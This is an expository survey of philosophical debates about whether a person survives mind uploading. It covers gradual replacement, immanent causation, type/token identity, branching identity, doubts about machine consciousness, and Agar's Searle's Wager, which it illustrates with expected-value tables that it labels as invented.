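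Wiley and Koene answer that even replacement in place involves some movement. A device cannot occupy exactly the same space as the neuron it replaces, so each neuron's function jumps by roughly 10 to 100 microns. This is the discontinuous motion that troubled Schneider and Corabi, on a smaller scale. If distance matters to survival, there must be either a cutoff or a gradual blend. With a cutoff, the patient would live if the new brain were within a certain distance and die if it were slightly further away. With a blend, two identical brains could contain different proportions of the original person and somebody new, and it is hard to say what a fraction of a new person would be. Wiley and Koene think it simpler to conclude that distance is irrelevant, and they suspect that only our own size makes a move of microns seem safer to us than a move of metres.

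They add that the tiny jumps in a whole brain total hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. That figure does not help their case much, because if a thousand people each step one metre, nobody has travelled a kilometre. The cutoff problem is a better argument, and it does not need the total.

Their second step applies the same reasoning to speed. Replacing a brain in 100 days, working around the clock, would require replacing 10,000 neurons every second, and doing it in a day would require a million a second. Wiley and Koene ask where along this range a patient would start to die, and again find both a cutoff and a blend unbelievable. Some people will object that only slow replacement keeps the stream of consciousness going. Wiley and Koene reply that those people need a theory of why speed should break the stream when the resulting brain is the same in every case. Wiley returned to this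 objection in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* (2019).

A critic may suspect that this is another argument like the one about the heap of sand. Wiley and Koene answer that everyone agrees the two ends of the series differ in the sand case, while in the uploading case this is disputed. They are right, but the heap still shows that the lack of a sharp line does not prove that two ends are alike. Someone with a separate reason to think that gradual replacement and scanning differ can treat the cases in the middle as vague.

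The argument does not show that anyone survives uploading. Schneider and Corabi could accept its conclusion, since they deny that a person survives either procedure. Wiley and Koene favour the view that a person survives both, and they think one person can split into two if the original brain also lives on.

### Weber and the causes of staying the same

Clas Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025) defends the view that gradual replacement preserves a person but scanning and copying does not, which Wiley and Koene call a fallacy. In 2017 the philosopher Eric Olson doubted that anyone held this view, although Dainton's position, as Chalmers reports it, comes close.

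Weber notes that an identical end product cannot settle whether a person survives, because someone exactly like your future self but with no causal connection to you would not even be a candidate for being you. But his main objection is to the second step. If the rate of replacement never matters to whether a thing lasts, that should hold for trees and cars as well as brains, yet almost everyone believes it can matter. A tree survives losing and regrowing its leaves, but if all its cells were instantly replaced, we would have a new tree.

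Weber agrees that it would be strange for speed itself to make this difference. He thinks speed is a sign of immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its later ones. For example, a stone is round today because it was round yesterday. In transeunt causation, one thing acts on another, as when a ball breaks a window. Weber uses immanent causation to explain why nobody could bring back a Michelangelo statue that had crumbled centuries ago. Even if we gathered all the original matter and arranged it just as before, we would have a replica, because the old statue would not have caused the new one's state in the right way.

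He measures the level of immanent causation by the share of an object's next state that its old parts cause. New parts become old once the object has incorporated them. In his simplified model, an object has 100 parts and takes three units of time to incorporate each new one. If the object replaces r parts per unit of time, then 3r parts are new at any moment once the process is under way, and the level of immanent causation is (100 − 3r)%. The following figures are for the tenth unit of time, except in the last row, which describes the moment after the switch.

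| Parts replaced per unit of time | New parts | Old parts | Level of immanent causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 97 | 97% |
| 5 | 15 | 85 | 85% |
| 10 | 30 | 70 | 70% |
| All 100 at once | 100 | 0 | 0% |

When ten of the 100 parts are replaced in each unit of time, all the original parts are gone by the tenth unit, but 70 of the replacements have been in place long enough to count as old. When all the parts are replaced at once, no old parts remain for the new ones to join. The biological brain influenced the devices that monitored it, but from outside, as a sitter influences a portrait.

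Weber concludes that gradual uploading involves one brain that slowly turns from living tissue into silicon, while instant replacement destroys one brain and substitutes another. This explains what the intermediate stages contribute, which was missing from the pessimist's reply that they carry identity from one system to the next. It also undercuts the claim that a person must survive both gradual and instant replacement or neither. Weber does not dispute the corresponding claim about scanning and instant replacement, and his own argument counts against surviving either.

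Weber relies on a narrow psychological theory to get from the same brain to the same person. It requires a person's later mental states to come from her earlier ones through a brain that persists. A wide psychological theory allows any cause, including a scan, so someone who holds it can agree with Weber about trees and brains and still expect to survive the scan at the clinic. Weber notes that a standard biological theory may also favour gradual replacement, because the organism can live on while surgeons replace its brain, whereas a destructive scan presumably kills the whole organism.

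Weber's account seems to imply that a sudden switch could be safe if the artificial neurons had already shared the brain's work for months, because they would be old parts by the time the biological neurons stopped. The account leaves open whether a replacement that takes minutes is too fast. That depends on how long a brain needs to incorporate a new part, and the model's three units of time are only a stipulation.

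Weber accepts that he must believe in either a sharp cutoff or a range of cases in which survival is indeterminate, but he argues that anyone who thinks trees survive slow but not sudden replacement already accepts the same about trees. He suggests that identity may be fully intact above some level of immanent causation, with borderline cases only below it. He thinks borderline survival is harder to accept for ourselves because we imagine our own futures from the inside, and we cannot imagine a borderline case of having an experience. He denies that this makes indeterminate survival impossible.

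Weber thinks Wiley and Koene need to explain why people are an exception to what we believe about ordinary objects. Chalmers's databases are a difficult case for him. When a company copies its records to a new server and wipes the old one, we would normally say it still has the same database, even though all the hardware is new. Weber could answer that a database is a pattern that many machines can store, while a tree is a particular material thing. His argument would then persuade only those who think a person is a particular thing too.

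## Can a copy count as you, and is uploading worth the risk?

If a person is a pattern, as a database may be, copying that pattern might be enough for her to survive. Mark Walker defends a qualified version of this idea. He accepts that a person loses something when technicians destroy her brain and start running her uploaded copy, but he thinks she may keep enough to make the loss worthwhile.

### The play and the manuscript

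If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, philosophers call the word a type and each appearance a token. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, applies the distinction to *Hamlet*. Shakespeare's manuscript is lost, but the play survives because it is a type and any faithful copy is a token of it.

Walker thinks "the same person" is ambiguous in the same way. A token person is one particular body and lasts only as long as that body does. A person type is a psychological pattern that many bodies could have. If technicians destroy a woman's brain and run a thousand uploads from the scan, the original token is gone and there are a thousand new tokens of her type. Nobody has to pick one of them as the real her. If the technicians leave her brain intact, she has a better claim to her old life than the upload does, because she is the same token as well as the same type.

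Walker's main argument that the type matters uses a story about a stroke. Powerful aliens tell you that within twelve hours a stroke will wipe out many of your memories and dull your intelligence. They cannot prevent it, but they can make a replica of you with healthy arteries, on condition that only one of the two bodies survives. Walker reports that most people he asked would rather the replica lived. He stipulates that you are choosing selfishly and would prefer life after the stroke to death. He argues that anyone who still picks the replica must expect to survive as the replica. That follows only if the people he asked kept to the stipulations, which is hard when living on after the stroke would burden one's family.

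In another story, we discover that aliens have been replacing everyone's body with an exact replica every night to protect us from radiation. Walker expects we would keep looking after our children and using our driving licences, and would not conclude that we were born that morning. This seems a fair prediction about behaviour, but Blackmore also looks after her future selves, even though she believes that none of them will be her.

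Walker also has a practical argument. If the law treated replicas as new people, a man who expected to survive replication could commit a murder, have himself replicated and come out with a clean record. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* applies the type/token distinction to other puzzles about legal and moral responsibility. The murder case is a good reason to hold replicas liable, but a legislature could do so without deciding whether they are the same people as the originals.

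Parfit thought that only the type matters, not the token. Walker thinks both matter, so uploading involves a real loss. He argues that it can still be rational to accept that loss in return for backup copies, sharper senses and greater intelligence.

Chalmers's molecule-for-molecule twin poses a problem for this account. The twin seems to be another token of Chalmers's type, so Chalmers would survive as a type if someone killed him and spared the twin. Walker could require tokens of one type to share an origin, as copies of *Hamlet* do, but then the pattern alone is not enough. People also change, unlike a finished play. A thousand uploads will soon have different memories. Walker deals with this by considering only the moment they wake, when they are all alike, which leaves it unclear how long they would remain tokens of the same type.

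### Faxing a mind

Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading can save people only if they are something like Walker's types. He compares uploading to faxing. A fax machine keeps the original sheet of paper and sends only information, which another machine prints on a new sheet. Goldwater thinks that if uploading transmits a person to a computer in the same way, that person must be the information in their brain and not the brain that stores it.

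The information that uploading copies is abstract, so it can exist in many places at once. A novel survives in a new edition even if every earlier copy has burned, but a painting whose canvas has burned does not survive in a perfect copy. Uploading can preserve minds only if they are like novels, but Goldwater points out that the leading theories of personal identity treat them as concrete particulars, like paintings. This is obvious for theories that say a person is an organism or a soul. He thinks it is also true of psychological theories, whose defenders often imagine memories travelling inside something, such as a transplanted brain. In John Locke's example, the soul of a prince carries his memories into the body of a cobbler. Such examples do not show that a mind could be moved by sending only its information.

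Goldwater is less convincing about psychological theories. A theorist who allows any cause can say that a person is a concrete series of mental states, each arising from earlier ones, and that a scan is one way for the next state to arise. The person is then neither an abstract pattern nor a particular brain. Goldwater discusses a related view, on which people are wholes made up of stages spread out over time. He answers that Napoleon's stages and those of the International Space Station also make up a whole, yet Napoleon never became a space station. But Napoleon and the space station lack the causal link that connects the woman's memories to her upload's.

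Goldwater also rejects Chalmers's step from gradual to instant uploading. He argues that replacing a brain bit by bit is not uploading, just as replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit is not faxing it, because nobody receives a fax. The patient ends up as a cyborg. This dispute is partly about the word "uploading", since Chalmers could drop the name "gradual uploading" and still ask why Dave would survive slow replacement but not sudden replacement inside the same skull. The objection is stronger against the further step to running a scan elsewhere. Wiley and Koene defend that step by arguing that distance is irrelevant.

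Goldwater does not say whether minds are abstract. Schneider and Corabi rejected the idea that they are because it conflicts with deep intuitions about people, but Mandik (2015), in *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, sees little reason to trust those intuitions without an independent check. Eric Olson objects that abstract objects don't do anything. Goldwater suggests that a defender could reply that composers revise symphonies, so abstract objects can at least change, and that a person's body could do whatever the abstract person cannot. The second reply is awkward for someone at the clinic, because if her body does the thinking and feeling, then the clinic is about to destroy what is afraid of dying.

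### One person on several branches

In 2015 Michael Cerullo proposed a theory called branching identity, in which one person's consciousness can continue in several successors. Under this theory, if Dave were uploaded nondestructively, the biological original (BioDave) and the upload (DigiDave) would both continue his consciousness, and neither would be a mere copy.

Cerullo starts from brain surgery. Surgeons sometimes remove one hemisphere of a patient's brain, and the patient carries on with the other. To treat severe epilepsy, they sometimes cut most of the connections between the hemispheres instead. Cerullo thinks this creates two separate streams of consciousness, though the interpretation of these cases is controversial. If either hemisphere alone would have continued the patient's consciousness, he sees no reason why the presence of the other should prevent it. Suppose surgeons separate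 the hemispheres, wake the right one and keep the left one frozen. It would be strange if what they later did with the left hemisphere determined whether the patient had already woken up.

*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* points out the same problem in Parfit's version of the psychological theory, according to which making a second upload would stop the first from being you.

On Cerullo's theory, a later being continues someone's consciousness if it has at least half of that person's psychological structure, a figure he takes from the hemisphere cases. To support the theory, he imagines machine parts that can take over from a person's neurons and hand control back every 30 milliseconds, too quickly for people to perceive a gap. If only the biological brain could continue the person's consciousness, new subjects would keep appearing in the middle of a single moment of experience,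 with no sign of it in the person's behaviour. Cerullo finds this absurd. But as in Chalmers's argument about fading consciousness, the set-up guarantees that the person will report nothing unusual, whichever theory is true.

Branching also raises a problem because identity is transitive. If BioDave and DigiDave are both Dave, they must be identical to each other, which contradicts the assumption that there are two of them. Cerullo tries to avoid this contradiction by replacing numerical identity with continuity of consciousness, which Dave could have with two successors, much as a mother can have two daughters. But he defines this continuity as experience continuing "within the same entity through time", so the contradiction returns if BioDave and DigiDave are each the same entity as Dave.

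Without those words, the theory is very close to Parfit's view that Dave survives as both successors but is identical to neither. Cerullo rejects Parfit's view because he thinks it denies that conscious experience exists. But Parfit denied that there is a separate self behind our experiences, and one can deny that without denying the experiences.

The rule about half a mind leads to another problem. Suppose an upload has exactly half of Dave's psychological structure, and a second upload has half of the first one's, and so only a quarter of Dave's. Under the rule, the second upload continues the first and the first continues Dave, but the second does not continue Dave, and identity cannot work that way.

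Walker's distinction between types and tokens avoids the contradiction more simply. BioDave and DigiDave can be the same type without being the same token, just as two copies of *Hamlet* are the same play without being one book. Goldwater makes a similar point about fission. Walker's view is consistent, but Dave cannot use it to work out what to expect when the scanner starts. Carboncopies' *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* defends branching even for a patient who stays awake during the scan. This is the hardest case for branching, because the patient's stream of consciousness seems to stay in his brain while a new one starts in the upload.

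### Pigliucci on simulated brains

None of this helps the woman at the clinic if her upload has no experiences. Massimo Pigliucci thinks a simulated brain would probably not produce consciousness. *Consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013) quotes him observing in a recorded discussion that a computer can simulate the chemistry of photosynthesis, but the simulation will never produce sugar. Chalmers agrees that simulated rain makes nothing wet. The two disagree about whether consciousness is like wetness or like arithmetic, where a simulated calculator gives real answers. The comparison with sugar explains Pigliucci's position well, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks consciousness is like arithmetic.

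Pigliucci's 2014 chapter in *Intelligence Unbound* makes a more specific objection, according to a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Neurons grow, form synapses, and release and respond to chemical signals, and Pigliucci argues that not just any material could do these things. Only experiments could show whether silicon neurons would work as well as living ones. This challenges Chalmers's assumption that someone could build a functional isomorph of the brain.

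Pigliucci also attacks the theory that the mind is a kind of computation. He cites the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who came to think that computation explains only some specialised mental processes. He adds that the mathematics of computing does not show that an ordinary digital computer can calculate everything that any machine can. The IEET commentary gives little weight to either point, because the first rests on Fodor's authority and the second assumes that uploads must run on conventional computers. It gives more weight to the point about neurons. *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, by Mogensen, has since questioned Chalmers's main argument that the material does not matter.

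Pigliucci argues more briefly that a person would not survive uploading. He repeats Chalmers's own pessimistic argument from nondestructive uploading and concludes that destructive uploading is suicide or perhaps murder, but he does not answer the argument about gradual replacement. His doubts about consciousness add more to the debate. They show only that nobody knows whether an upload would be conscious, but that uncertainty may be reason enough not to upload.

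### Searle's Wager

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, uses this uncertainty to argue against uploading. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to move their minds into computers and become vastly more intelligent. John Searle holds that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. He imagines a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, and argues that nothing in the room understands Chinese. If Searle is right, a destructive upload kills the patient and leaves an unconscious machine that talks like her.

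Agar calls his argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's wager that it is prudent to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist. Pascal's wager offers an infinite reward, so any chance that God exists is enough to justify belief. Uploading offers no infinite reward, so Agar has to consider how likely Searle is to be right. Suppose you are 80% sure that computers can think. You could defend that view confidently in a seminar, but if you uploaded, you would be accepting a 20% chance of death. Agar believes that this risk, or even a somewhat lower one, makes uploading irrational.

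People who have the option to upload will probably have a lot to lose. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey predicts that new treatments will eventually add years to our lives faster than we use them up. Agar expects medicine to reach that point before anyone can upload. People considering uploading would then have very long, healthy lives ahead of them, and could improve their brains without replacing them.

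Agar also thinks the extra benefits of uploading are worth less than they seem. Most of us would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both have an expected payout of $100,000, because the first million buys most of what we want. Similarly, moderate enhancements would let people stay healthy and learn languages easily, and few people have desires that only an enormous intelligence could satisfy. Someone that intelligent might even stop caring about their children, a prospect that would horrify most parents now.

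Trying the procedure on other people first would not show whether Searle was right, because their uploads would claim to be conscious either way. Keeping the original brain alive would avoid the bet, but Agar doubts that ordinary humans could live safely alongside machines whose powers kept growing.

### The wager in numbers

The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how much depends on these judgements. It sets the value of death at 0 and that of a long, healthy biological life at 100. The expected value of uploading is the chance of surviving it multiplied by the value of life as an upload.

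| Person deciding | Value of not uploading | Value of life as an upload | Chance of survival | Expected value of uploading | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, expects a modest gain | 100 | 120 | 80% | 96 | Don't upload |
| Healthy, expects a large gain | 100 | 200 | 80% | 160 | Upload |
| Healthy, expects a large gain, also doubts identity | 100 | 200 | 40% | 80 | Don't upload |
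| Weeks to live, expects a modest gain | 1 | 120 | 80% | 96 | Upload |
| Weeks to live, also doubts identity | 1 | 120 | 40% | 48 | Upload |

A healthy person whose current life is worth 100, and who has an 80% chance of surviving uploading, should upload if life as an upload is worth more than 125 (100 ÷ 0.8). Agar's 20% risk is therefore decisive only for people who think uploading would improve their lives by less than a quarter. His claim that radical enhancement has modest value matters as much as his doubts about machine consciousness. According to IEET, Neil Levy objected that the wager's principle of rational choice does not properly guide action. Agar replied in the journal *AI and Society*, and *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014) discusses the exchange.

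Agar considers only two possibilities: the upload is conscious and is you, or it is not conscious at all. He leaves out a conscious upload who is somebody else. The rows with doubts about identity assume an 80% chance that the upload is conscious and a 50% chance that a conscious upload would be the original person, so the chance of both is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. This lower probability strengthens Agar's case, because a healthy person would now need life as an upload to be worth more than 250. Walker thinks that a conscious upload preserves the type, so he would keep the 80% and subtract something for the lost token. If he subtracted 50, the large gain would have an expected value of 0.8 × 150 = 120, and uploading would still be the better choice.

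The answer for the dying woman depends much less on the details. She gives up only a few weeks of life, so on these numbers a chance of survival above 1 in 120 is enough to justify uploading. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for the terminally ill, and thanks Walker for the point, but he expects few people to be terminally ill by the time uploading is possible.

The calculation also treats death as the worst outcome, but it may not be. Whoever controlled the computer could keep an upload in misery for a very long time. If the woman thought there was a 1% chance of this and valued it at −5,000, that would subtract 50 from her expected value, enough to change her decision in the last row.

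### Betting on survival

Mandik finds the cases for and against surviving an upload equally compelling, and he suspects that the debate has reached a stalemate. He asks instead what would happen to people who bet that they would survive. He takes the idea from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which radiation from colliding neutron stars is about to destroy all life on Earth. Uploads offer the biological humans a last chance to upload, but the humans refuse because they do not think uploading is survival, and they die. Refusing in their position is prudent only for someone who is almost certain that uploading would be death, or who would not want to live as an upload.

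Mandik calls the willingness to make such a bet metaphysical daring. The less the successor resembles the original, the more daring the bet requires. Teletransportation requires some, since the traveller gets a new body, though one of the same kind. A digital emulation of the whole body requires more. An emulation of the brain alone, or a rough one that leaves out everything smaller than a neuron, requires still more. Someone who expects to survive as a program built from her social media posts needs the most.

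Mandik then compares Mary, who thinks backups will help her survive, with Bob, who thinks they would only be copies. To avoid assuming that uploads have minds, he speaks of quasi-beliefs, states that affect behaviour as beliefs do, whether or not they are real beliefs. Mary makes backups, which inherit her quasi-belief and make more backups. Bob makes none, so one accident can kill him and leave no copy behind. In evolutionary terms, Mary's attitude is fitter than Bob's.

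Being more daring also reduces the storage each backup needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human brain contains about 10¹⁵ bits of information. The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt thinks a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, could record a person's mannerisms, memories, feelings and values. Someone who accepted Rothblatt's figure could store 125 backups in the space needed for one at Moravec's. Mandik notes that in computer simulations of evolution, smaller digital organisms have outcompeted larger ones because more of them fit in the available memory.

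The success of Mary's descendants would not show that Mary had survived, and Mandik does not claim that it would. Mary's quasi-belief would spread just as well if every destructive scan killed someone, or if no upload was ever conscious. Competition for memory might even make matters worse, because it would favor uploads that left out anything they did not need to keep copying themselves.

Mandik also suggests that the bet can be reasonable because we already care about things that will outlast us, such as our children, our work and our species. This is a good reason to want uploads to exist, but a weaker reason to undergo a scan that destroys your brain, since parents care about their children without expecting to survive as them.

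He ends by remarking that the victors may get to "rewrite metaphysics". They could decide what everyone meant by "the same person", and on the deflationary view there would be little else to decide. But if survival is a further fact, Mary may have died in her first scan, and none of her descendants could tell.
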